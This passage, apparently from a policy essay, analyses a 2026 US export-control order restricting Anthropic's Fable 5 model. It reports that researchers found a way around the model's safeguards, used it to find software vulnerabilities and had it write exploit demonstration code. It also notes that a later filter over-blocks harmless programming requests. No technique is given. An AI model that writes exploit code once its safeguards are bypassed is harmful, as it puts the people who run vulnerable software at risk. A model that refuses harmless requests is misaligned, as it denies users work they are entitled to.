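The immediate cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Lutnick's letter cited a military danger. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, and News Times (2026), citing Bloomberg's reporting, said Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts can all be true if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence that it had increased.

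Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the discovery was very weak evidence of a step change, because an ordinary model would have produced the same result.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Still, officials could reasonably have worried that one way around Fable 5's safeguards would lead to others. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

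In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the decision. They also asked whether officials had compared the models with others still in public use, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technology, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others pointed out that export rules do not normally cover remote use, which is how customers use AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

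#### What kind of restraint it was

The order limited who could use two finished models, but its published terms did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI", so they evidently did not see the episode as a step towards halting development.

The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models. Officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government therefore gained more access to frontier AI while restricting other people's access.

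Lutnick could act much faster than the diplomats in Geneva because he did not need any rival's consent. The company was American, there was already a law he could try to use, and his order took nothing away from US forces. Officials alarmed by a new drone program could likewise forbid its developer to share it with foreigners. That might slow the program's spread, but it would not stop the US armed forces from buying it or China from writing its own.
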